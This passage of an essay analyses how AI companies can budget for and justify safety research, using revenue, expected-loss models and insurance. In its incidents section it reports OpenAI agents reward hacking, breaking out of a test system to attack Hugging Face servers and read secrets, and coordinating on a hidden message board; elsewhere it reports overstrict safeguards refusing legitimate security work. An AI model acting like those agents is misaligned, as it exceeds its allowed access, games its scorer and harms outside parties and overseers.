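With a fixed share, safety compute grows and shrinks with the company. Fennick's would be half as large in the third year as in the first, even though its dangerous models would still exist. A ring-fenced sum avoids that cut and makes multi-year work easier to plan, but it would be only 2% of R&D compute in the second year, just as Fennick was building much stronger models.

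Promising whichever amount is larger is the best simple rule for a company growing this fast, although it is expensive in a slump. Fennick should set the fixed amount low enough that it could still pay it after losing a major customer.

A threshold brings in more money when there is a specific reason to spend it, but it is hard to decide when the company has crossed the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development if a model reached "Critical" cyber risk. Fortune also reported that the company had determined that Astra presented such a risk. In its own posts, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that level.

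Even this uncertain result led OpenAI to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and Fortune described the August pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. Fennick could make the rule clearer by releasing the extra money as soon as its tests can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. If Fennick waited for proof, it would have a reason to keep testing while it trained the model further.

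Thresholds also leave little time to prepare. In the table, Fennick's safety budget jumps from $120 million to $900 million in a year, and it could easily waste much of the increase. OpenAI had to do substantial engineering work after its July incident, and many Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August while the company caught up. A company that uses thresholds should hire people and build secure test systems before it reaches one, so some of the budget has to come early.

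### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

An endowment can pay for safety research without that research having to compete for money in a company's quarterly budget. The largest potential example is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI and committed $25 billion in October 2025. That is about half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but most of the money may go to work unrelated to AI safety.

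The OpenAI Foundation divides its $25 billion commitment between two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for what it calls AI resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Taylor (2026) lists three initial areas within AI resilience: the effects of AI on children and young people, protection against biological threats, and AI model safety. Model safety includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research into preventing or detecting safety problems. Taylor doesn't say how much each programme will receive or when the Foundation will have spent the full amount.

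If half the money went to AI resilience and a third of that to model safety, model safety would get about $4.2 billion, but this is only an illustration and the true amount could be much higher or lower. The near-term sums are smaller. Taylor expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Splitting $1 billion equally among those four, and then splitting the resilience share equally among its three areas, would give model safety about $83 million.

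The endowment also depends partly on OpenAI's fortunes. The Foundation's stake in the company becomes more valuable as OpenAI succeeds, according to the announcement DHInsights quotes. If a serious accident sharply reduced OpenAI's value, the Foundation would have less to spend on safety just when the need for it became obvious. The Foundation could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and investing the money elsewhere.

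Grants can support people outside OpenAI, including researchers who want to criticize its methods, but they can't replace the company's own safety budget. Some experiments require OpenAI's unreleased models and the chips to run them. The Foundation could pay a university team to study whether Astra's successor hides its mistakes, but OpenAI would still decide whether the team could use the model.

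## Justifying the spending by the revenue it brings

Defenders of safety budgets often argue that safety research pays for itself by attracting customers. In an article on Anthropic's appeal to businesses, VentureBeat argued that businesses want "predictable behavior, compliance-ready architectures, and operational stability." If so, the revenue from safety research might justify giving chips to a safety team even when customers are waiting for capacity.

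The argument has four premises:

1. Buyers value systems they can depend on.
2. Safety and reliability research makes systems more dependable.
3. Buyers can tell which systems are more dependable.
4. They then pay more, buy more or stay longer.

For reliability research, the evidence is fairly good for every premise except the last, where it is thin. For research on preventing rare catastrophes, the argument fails at the third premise, because customers can't see what they are getting.

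### What business customers want

Companies that use AI seem to care about dependability. In a survey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk. When asked what kept them from using AI agents at full scale, 62% named security and risk concerns, and 38% named technical limitations. A developer that could ease those concerns would presumably sell more.

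The consultancy McKinsey ran the survey with Stanford. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents as people at about 500 organizations who are responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They may worry more about risk than the colleagues who choose which model to buy.

Large companies also spend money on responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organizations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on it. This spending covers things like specialists, technical systems and legal services, so much of it probably never reaches the model's developer. But it gives some indication of what a more dependable model could be worth. If a bank spends $25 million a year on checking its AI systems, and a better model would cut that by a fifth, the bank could pay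 the developer up to $5 million more a year without being worse off.

In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey, quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), organizations that had switched to a new model most often cited security and safety as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). This is some of the best evidence that safety affects purchases, but it isn't strong. The four figures are close together, and "security and safety" includes protecting a customer's data, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

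### Safety research that became part of the product

Training on human feedback is the best example of safety research that later made money. In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI was looking for ways to align AI systems with human preferences. The team first taught a simulated figure to do backflips, using people's judgements of its attempts, and later moved on to language models. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year.

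OpenAI might not have paid for the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback without a safety motive. In 2017 it had no chatbot to improve, and training a simulated robot to do a backflip had no obvious way to bring in revenue. Once companies were trying to sell chatbots, though, somebody would very likely have developed the method for commercial reasons. The safety motive probably brought it forward by a few years, which is worth a lot, but much less than all the revenue ChatGPT has earned.

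Human feedback is also a favorable example, because people remember it for its commercial success. To work out the average return on safety research, a company would have to include the projects that never led to a product.

Newer models are often more dependable, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from reliability research. One test in Stanford HAI's report measures how well models handle a false belief that the user states as their own. Newer models scored 62.6% and older ones 52.5%, but general progress could explain the difference. The report also cites studies in which training a model for one goal made it worse at another, including cases where improving safety reduced accuracy.

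The better the commercial case for a project, the less it needs a safety budget, because the product department should be willing to pay for it. A safety manager who justifies spending by the revenue it brings will therefore have a strong case for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, and a weak one for projects such as testing whether a model hides its mistakes from its developers. Researchers will also notice which proposals get approved, and may start proposing more work that brings in revenue.

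### What a customer can see

Customers can measure reliability. One test in Stanford HAI's report counts how often models add false information when they summarize news articles. Among the 15 best models, the rate ranged from 1.8% to 5.4%. At those rates, a customer that summarized 1,000 articles would get false information in about 18 summaries from the best of these models and 54 from the worst. The customer could run a similar test on its own documents before signing a contract.

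Customers don't always choose the model that makes things up least. On a harder test of factual knowledge, Stanford HAI gives a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and 61% for the larger and more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. A model can have a low rate because it declines to answer questions it would get wrong, even if it answers fewer correctly. Customers who paid more for Opus evidently did so because it can do harder work.

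Protection against a rare catastrophe is much harder for customers to see. Suppose one company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a competitor's have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the first company would have a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the second. Most of the time, customers would see no difference between them, even though the first company's models were ten times as likely to cause a disaster each year.

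Published safety tests could help buyers, but developers rarely report comparable results. Stanford HAI found that, for seven leading models, almost all the developers reported results on standard capability tests, but most results on safety and responsible AI tests were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the safety and responsible AI tests. The report notes that companies do plenty of testing internally, but a buyer can't use those results to compare them.

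A short trial can also mislead a buyer, because most customers only see how a model behaves in normal use. Several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings for normal use on the AILuminate safety test, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards.

Without good measurements, buyers have to rely on reputation, and a company can build a reputation for safety by talking about danger. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing." Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly, then two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. Customers who hear that a model is dangerously good at hacking can also infer that it is good with software.

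Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on everyday chatbot errors, while using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If she is right, some customers have been paying for Anthropic's reputation without checking how often its chatbot makes errors, though they could have.

### Whether customers pay more or stay longer

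Consumers who trust AI more are more likely to pay for it, but they don't seem willing to pay a higher price. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI to take on various tasks. Each additional unit of trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. For example, if half the people at one level of trust would pay, about 60% of those one unit higher would. Among those who would pay something, trust was not significantly related to the amount.

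People also offered less money for uses where mistakes could do the most harm. The median was $8.99 a month for workplace and professional support, $5 for medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. These are survey answers, not purchases, and some people may simply be more trusting than others. A company can't assume that making its model safer would move customers from one group to the other.

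An experiment on privacy was more encouraging. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what economic theory recommends, and people who used the personalized service bid more than that. So people will pay for protection against a harm they can't foresee, as long as somebody guarantees it. The study cautions that real labels may send a weaker signal. AI companies also can't guarantee that their models will never contribute to a catastrophe.

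Anthropic is known for safety and has grown quickly, but its growth is poor evidence that customers were paying for protection against catastrophe. SaaStr, a site about business software, cites data from the research firm ETR showing that adoption of Anthropic's Claude among businesses rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 62% to 56%. ETR attributes much of Claude's growth to coding assistants. Reliability probably helped, since programmers notice when code doesn't run.

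Other surveys don't settle the matter. TechBriefly (2025) reports a Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical decision-makers that gave Anthropic 32% of business use and OpenAI 25%. If each respondent had named one main provider, that gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so OpenAI could have been ahead. The venture capital firm a16z found that 44% of large companies used Anthropic's models in production, but OpenAI still had about 56% of spending.

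EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that the survey covered 100 chief information officers, and attributes OpenAI's lead to being first, brand trust and integration with other software. Trust may therefore have helped the company with the weaker reputation for safety. The Decoder reports that trust in both OpenAI and Anthropic had grown in the same survey. If customers trust every leading company more, they may buy more AI without favouring the one that spent most on safety.

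A company that is short of chips may also be unable to serve the customers its reputation attracts. When Anthropic limited how much customers could use in 2026, more demand would mostly have made customers wait longer. The company would have gained by raising prices or by replacing some customers with better-paying ones, but the consumer study suggests that trust has little effect on price. The revenue argument is therefore weakest when chips are scarce, which is also when other teams most want the safety team's chips.

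### Calculating a return

*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for companies that have to justify this kind of spending. Three of the five authors work at IBM, which makes software for managing AI risks. The framework distinguishes economic returns, such as revenue and lower costs, from reputational returns, such as customers' trust, which may turn into money later. It also counts new skills and tools as "real options", meaning small investments that let a company take up an opportunity later. OpenAI's backflip experiment is a good example.

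For economic returns they use a standard formula:

return on investment = (discounted returns − cost) ÷ cost

In their example, a company with $100 million in revenue spends $1 million on a system for managing AI risks and so avoids a fine of 6% of its revenue a year later. At a discount rate of 10%, the avoided fine is worth $5.4 million, and the return is 440%. This assumes the company would certainly have been fined. If the chance of a fine were one in ten, the expected benefit would be $0.54 million, and the company should expect to lose almost half of the $1 million it spent.

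The formula works for revenue too. Suppose Fennick, the invented company, has $4 billion a year in sales and spends $30 million on reducing fabricated answers. That year it loses 9% of its customers instead of the usual 10%, which preserves $40 million in annual sales. Serving those customers costs half of that, and 10% of them leave each year afterwards. The table shows the return over three years, using the same discount rate.

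| What explains the change | Value of the gain | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The project explains all of it | $49m | 64% |
| The project explains half of it | $25m | −18% |
| The project explains all of it, but a waiting list would have filled the gaps | $0 | −100% |

The result depends mostly on how much of the improvement Fennick can credit to the project. Fennick could estimate this by giving the more reliable version to a random half of its customers for a few months and comparing how many in each half renew. Research on loss of control has no equivalent test, because almost certainly neither half would experience a disaster.

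Companies that use AI report benefits from responsible AI policies. In Stanford HAI's survey, 36% of respondents reported better operations, 30% greater customer trust, and 28% better business outcomes, such as revenue, while 20% saw no significant effect. The policies had slowed product releases according to 16% of respondents and sped them up according to 19%. Many respondents were probably assessing policies they had helped to write.

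In a McKinsey survey, organizations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had affected their earnings by more than 5%. McKinsey concludes that such spending is not "a tax on innovation," but the survey can't show that. Large companies with successful AI projects have more money for safeguards and more AI to safeguard, so the earnings could have come first. The results are also about companies that use AI, and a bank's return on checking its chatbot is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would earn from safety research.

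### The alignment tax

Safety can also reduce sales. A company may give up performance, speed or revenue to make its systems safer, a loss known as the alignment tax. Customers notice the loss quickly when a model refuses a legitimate request.

After Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, security researchers complained that its safeguards were too strict. According to the newsletter *AI Waves 13*, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM found that the model refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche reported that the safeguards treated a request for secure code as hacking work. The safeguards also checked files and search results, so they could block a request because of text the user hadn't written. Anthropic conceded that it had made the safeguards too strict.

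Some of the safeguards were invisible, which made things worse. Such safeguards may prevent misuse, but an honest customer can't distinguish their effects from those of an unreliable product. The research platform alphaXiv objected that a scientist who got a silently weakened answer couldn't tell whether the idea, the implementation or the AI provider was at fault. In an apology that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, with few false positives, but called this "the wrong tradeoff."

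Anthropic also began keeping Fable users' prompts for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts promised it would keep nothing. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), an unsigned news digest, reports that Microsoft told its employees not to use the model for work. Mowshowitz lists data retention as one of several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with some unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, but nobody has shown how much revenue the retention rule cost.

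In September, Anthropic introduced a system that runs automated monitoring in customers' own clouds, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. By late November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. This change is probably the best commercial case for research on safeguards, because a company that can catch misuse without storing its customers' data can win back customers without giving up the protection.

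OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to the alignment tax when they announced new models that September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. OpenAI also planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

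Anthropic's percentages could reflect better research or a greater tolerance for risk. Suppose its old filter stopped 100 medical questions, 95 of them harmless. A more accurate filter could let 85 of the harmless ones through and still stop all five dangerous ones. Making the old filter less sensitive could also reduce the number of questions stopped by 85%, but might let most of the dangerous ones through. Customers would be pleased with either change, though only the first would be a return on safety research. To know which change a company had made, a buyer would need to know how many dangerous requests each filter missed.

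Enforcing its rules can also reduce a company's revenue. Customers that Anthropic flagged for violating its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At third-quarter sales levels, that would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter, at least twice the estimated compute cost of Anthropic's safety research. The loss from stricter enforcement would probably be smaller, because some flagged customers would change their behaviour and stay, other customers would use the freed capacity, and some of the violations may have had nothing to do with safety.

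A delayed release costs money too. If a new model would add $1 billion in sales each quarter until its successor arrives, holding it back for two weeks would cost about $150 million.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public loss of business came from limits on how customers could use its models. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which required defence contractors to certify that they weren't using its models in Pentagon work, according to a news report in Fortune (2026).

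The contract was worth only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Only hundreds of millions of that came from Pentagon work. The estimate also included business from other customers who might interpret the restrictions broadly and stay away.

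Anthropic had an incentive to emphasize the damage in court and play it down to customers. A few days before the lawsuit, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Both this and the court claims could be true if a few large customers accounted for most of the risk. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously in 2026, but it might have grown more without the dispute.

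The refusal may have won some customers too. On 28 February, a day after the dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US rankings, Lightsource reports. Free downloads don't bring in much money, though, and some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity about a company in the news.

The courts have split over the designations. A judge in San Francisco struck one down in August and blocked the wider federal ban, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protections in their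 contracts.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both based part of their case on reliability. Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A customer that wants a tool to work in every situation may see a safety restriction as a defect, even if the model otherwise performs well.

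Use restrictions need very little compute or research, so the resulting lost sales shouldn't count against the research budget. A board might still conclude that anything called safety is bad for business. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that safety has become a constraint on Anthropic and not a lasting competitive advantage, because it brings legal exposure, slower releases and fewer possible customers. That fairly describes use restrictions and overcautious filters, but not most reliability research, since a law firm, for example, won't buy less because a model has stopped inventing court cases.

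## Justifying the spending by losses avoided

A company can estimate what the disasters its safety team prevents would have cost it, even though customers can't see them. Finance departments already do this for fires, fraud and hacking. They list the harmful events, estimate how likely each one is in a given year and what it would cost, and multiply the two to get an expected loss. Safety research is worth its price if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

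Fennick, the invented company, might start with this list:

| Event | Chance in a year | Cost to Fennick | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users sue over harm from a chatbot | 40% | $50m | $20m |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | 20% | $200m | $40m |
| A court halts sales of a model | 5% | $200m | $10m |
| A thief copies the model weights | 2% | $1,500m | $30m |

Suppose a $12 million research project would make Fennick's agents less likely to break rules, and so cut the chance of a break-in from 20% to 12%. The expected loss would fall by $16 million (8% of $200 million), and the project would pay for itself within a year. If the improvement lasted three years, it would be worth about $40 million at a discount rate of 10%. The improvement might not last that long, because Fennick will replace its models and the method may not work on the new ones.

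Fennick also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If customers leave after an accident, its share price will drop because investors expect lower sales. The list can include the lost sales or the drop in the share price, but not both.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The list shows whether a particular project is worthwhile. To set a total budget, Fennick also needs to know how quickly the added benefit shrinks as it spends more. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb worked this out for companies protecting their data.

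They start with three numbers: the probability that someone attacks (t), the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security (v, the "vulnerability"), and the cost of a successful attack (λ). They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss before any new spending is v × L. In the simpler of their two main cases, spending z dollars reduces the probability that an attack succeeds to:

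S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens at:

best z = [(vβαL)^(1 ÷ (β + 1)) − 1] ÷ α

The inputs in the following example are invented. Fennick has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $5 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. If it spends z million dollars on safety, the chance falls to 0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.01z). This makes α 0.01 and β 1, and the formula gives:

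best z = (√(0.01 × 500) − 1) ÷ 0.01 = (2.236 − 1) × 100 ≈ 124

Fennick should therefore spend about $124 million a year, which lowers its expected loss from $500 million to about $224 million.

| Safety spending | Chance of the accident | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $500m | $500m |
| $50m | 6.7% | $333m | $383m |
| $124m | 4.5% | $224m | $347m |
| $200m | 3.3% | $167m | $367m |
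| $400m | 2% | $100m | $500m |

The total in the last column changes little near the best outlay of $124 million. Spending $200 million instead costs Fennick only about $20 million more overall and makes the accident noticeably less likely. At $400 million, Fennick is no worse off than if it had spent nothing, and the accident is a fifth as likely. A board that also cares about the people an accident would hurt therefore has a good reason to spend more than $124 million.

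Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, in both of their main cases, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Because this is a maximum, a company that spends 37% as a rule of thumb will usually spend more than is optimal under the model. When β is 1, as in Fennick's case, the maximum is 25%, and Fennick's $124 million is just below that share of the expected loss.

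The ceiling depends on the first dollar reducing the expected loss the most. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has some security and can add to it a little at a time, with no fixed costs. Research often doesn't meet these assumptions. If a $450 million programme would remove the whole $500 million expected loss, and half the programme would achieve nothing, Fennick should spend the full $450 million, which is 90% of its expected loss.

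In Gordon and Loeb's second case, very weak defences are so expensive to improve that the company may do best to leave them alone. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. An AI company could use this to argue against research on a safeguard that testers nearly always defeat. But the model leaves out the option of delaying the product until the safeguard works.

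Changing Fennick's inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Best outlay | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | $124m | $224m |
| The accident has a 20% chance | $216m | $316m |
| The accident has a 5% chance | $58m | $158m |
| The accident has a 2% chance | $0 | $100m |
| Each dollar achieves half as much | $116m | $316m |
| Each dollar achieves twice as much | $108m | $158m |

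To choose the right budget, Fennick needs a much more accurate estimate of the accident's probability than of how well safety research works. It can be wrong about the research by a factor of two and still choose nearly the right budget. A research team can run experiments to find out how well its methods work, but the probability of the accident is harder to estimate.

Gordon and Loeb also say their model isn't intended for catastrophic losses, which worry safety researchers most. It assumes a risk-neutral company, which treats a 10% chance of losing $5 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. They say this is unrealistic when the loss would be catastrophic. A $5 billion accident would cost Fennick more than a year's sales and could put it out of business, so its owners might reasonably pay more than $124 million to make one less likely.

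### What incidents and lawsuits cost

A list of avoided losses should draw on real events where possible. The most useful recent example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 700 of its agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

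There seems to be no public total for what the break-in cost OpenAI. The company had to investigate, rebuild its test systems and deal with several state attorneys general, and the break-in was one reason it paused training for two weeks. Better monitoring has also been expensive, but most of that cost shouldn't count as a loss, because OpenAI needed the monitoring anyway and the break-in only forced it to pay sooner.

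California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organizations lost, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But Bonta also accuses the company of deceiving the public. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. A finance department can't usefully estimate the cost of this lawsuit until it knows what a court would count as a violation.

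Bonta's other demands could matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI as a whole has been losing money, so it is unclear how to calculate those profits. The cost of a court order that delayed a model would be easier to estimate. If a two-week delay cost $150 million, as in the earlier example, it would cost 750 times as much as the $200,000 penalty.

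Boone adds that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed users, including by giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land (2026). These are penalties the states are seeking, so a list of potential losses should give a probability for each.

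Character.AI, which runs AI companions that people chat with, shows how bad the outcome can be for a smaller company. Once valued at more than $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. The whole difference should not be attributed to neglecting safety, since a start-up can lose its value for many reasons and the earlier valuation reflected investors' hopes. Still, the case suggests that lawsuits can be a major cost for an AI company.

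### Whether research would have prevented the loss

A safety team can't claim credit for avoiding a loss that a basic precaution would also have prevented. For each event on the list, the company should ask whether preventing it required new research or only applying what engineers already knew.

Much of what went wrong in July was ordinary. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but let all of them reach a shared component with network access, which security engineers have known to avoid for decades. An employee told Booth (2026), for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that OpenAI didn't monitor its test system by default. People also missed chances to intervene. Sabin reports that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in May. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same board,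 and the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened.

OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. It had disabled some safeguards for the test to see what the models could do. This is strong evidence that existing controls could have stopped the attack or cut it short.

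Controls don't explain why hundreds of agents tried to break in. Forlini describes their behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers never intended. The agents had already worked out how to answer the test without solving it properly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. According to Sabin, OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their surroundings. OpenAI says it has patched most of the reward hacks it has seen but that some still get through, so preventing them remains an unsolved research problem.

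Some fixes take a moderate amount of work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit", and Forlini reports that the agents behaved worst when their task might be impossible and they had plenty of time. Letting an agent report that a task is impossible, and rewarding it when the report is correct, might take a few weeks and doesn't need a new research programme.

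The loss in July is therefore a better argument for security and monitoring than for long-term research. The case for research gets stronger as the models improve, because a test system that contains one model may not contain the next. The OpenAI employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do."

The lawsuits over ChatGPT are a stronger justification for spending on research. A firewall can't stop a chatbot from encouraging a user's paranoia, because the harm is in what the model says. Preventing it means training the model to disagree with users when it should, and researchers have made measurable progress on that in small models. Character.AI's case probably involves both research and ordinary safeguards. A company can keep children off a companion service without any research, but it is much harder to recognise over months of conversation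 that a teenager is in danger.

A company can use Gordon and Loeb's numbers to divide the credit for avoided losses between controls and research. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can make attacks less likely to succeed but not less likely to happen. With AI agents, a company can do both, because the attacker is its own model. Suppose one of Fennick's agents has a 50% chance each year of attempting something serious, and the attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. The chance of the $5 billion accident is then 10%, as before. If better controls halve the 20%, Fennick's expected loss falls by $250 million. If research then halves the 50%, the expected loss falls by another $125 million.

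The research would have been worth $250 million if it had come first. Fennick should price the cheapest improvement first, then judge the next one by the loss that remains. A safety or security team that values its work as if the company had no other defences will claim too much.

### What liability law and insurance add

Without liability, many of the costs on Fennick's list would fall on other people. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim of strict liability, according to PPC Land. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it was careful. The state also accuses OpenAI of negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. Safety research helps against both claims if it prevents the harm. If the harm happens anyway, the research may still help against a negligence claim, because the company can show the court what it did to prevent the harm.

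Research can also weaken a company's legal position. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a published finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous". A company that studies a danger and then ignores the results may look worse in court than one that never studied it. A research budget therefore needs to include money for acting on the findings, although lawyers might conclude instead that the company should do less research.

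Liability gives a company too little reason to spend on safety when the damages could exceed what it can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If Fennick had only $1 billion in assets, the $5 billion accident could cost it at most $1 billion, and people outside the company would bear the other $4 billion. Fennick's expected loss would be $100 million instead of $500 million, and by the same formula its best safety spending would drop from $124 million to zero.

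Insurance could help by putting a price on the risk. If an insurer offered Fennick a premium $30 million lower in return for better monitoring of its agents, the finance department could enter $30 million as a saving without estimating any probabilities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) studies when insurance makes companies safer. Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it meets certain standards, or pay for safety research themselves. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, though he says it didn't fund the research.

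Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose an insurer covers the first $1 billion of Fennick's $5 billion accident and charges the same premium however safe Fennick is. Fennick then has $4 billion at stake, and the best amount for it to spend on safety falls from $124 million to $100 million. If the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of the claims and lowered the premium as Fennick became safer, the best amount would return to $124 million.

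Insurers don't always check carefully. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. He expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers, since customers can take their business elsewhere. But ordinary policies typically exclude those catastrophes, so an AI company is most likely to get an insurance price for the smaller losses that it could have estimated without an insurer.

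Trout doesn't expect the market to fix this on its own. He proposes that governments require the largest AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance, preferably from a single specialized insurer that they own jointly. He would not accept an insurer owned by just one developer (a pure captive), because the risk would stay inside the company.

A shared insurer would have a better reason to fund safety research than any one of its members. Trout finds that AI companies spend too little on this research partly because they pay upfront and competitors share the benefit. Suppose a $60 million project would reduce expected losses by $25 million at each of four developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering the losses of all four would expect to save $100 million.

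### When the law requires the work

A company doesn't need to estimate expected losses to justify safety work that the law requires before it can sell its product. If Fennick has to pass a $10 million safety test before selling anything, it should compare the $10 million with the profit on all its sales. Fennick sells $4 billion a year and spends half of that on serving customers, so a month without sales would cost it about $167 million, and it would pay for the test even if it thought the test was useless.

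OpenAI has at least one duty close to this. Bonta and other officials cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee needs evidence to review, so OpenAI has to pay for at least some testing. The agreement didn't prevent the hack, which suggests a required review can leave large gaps.

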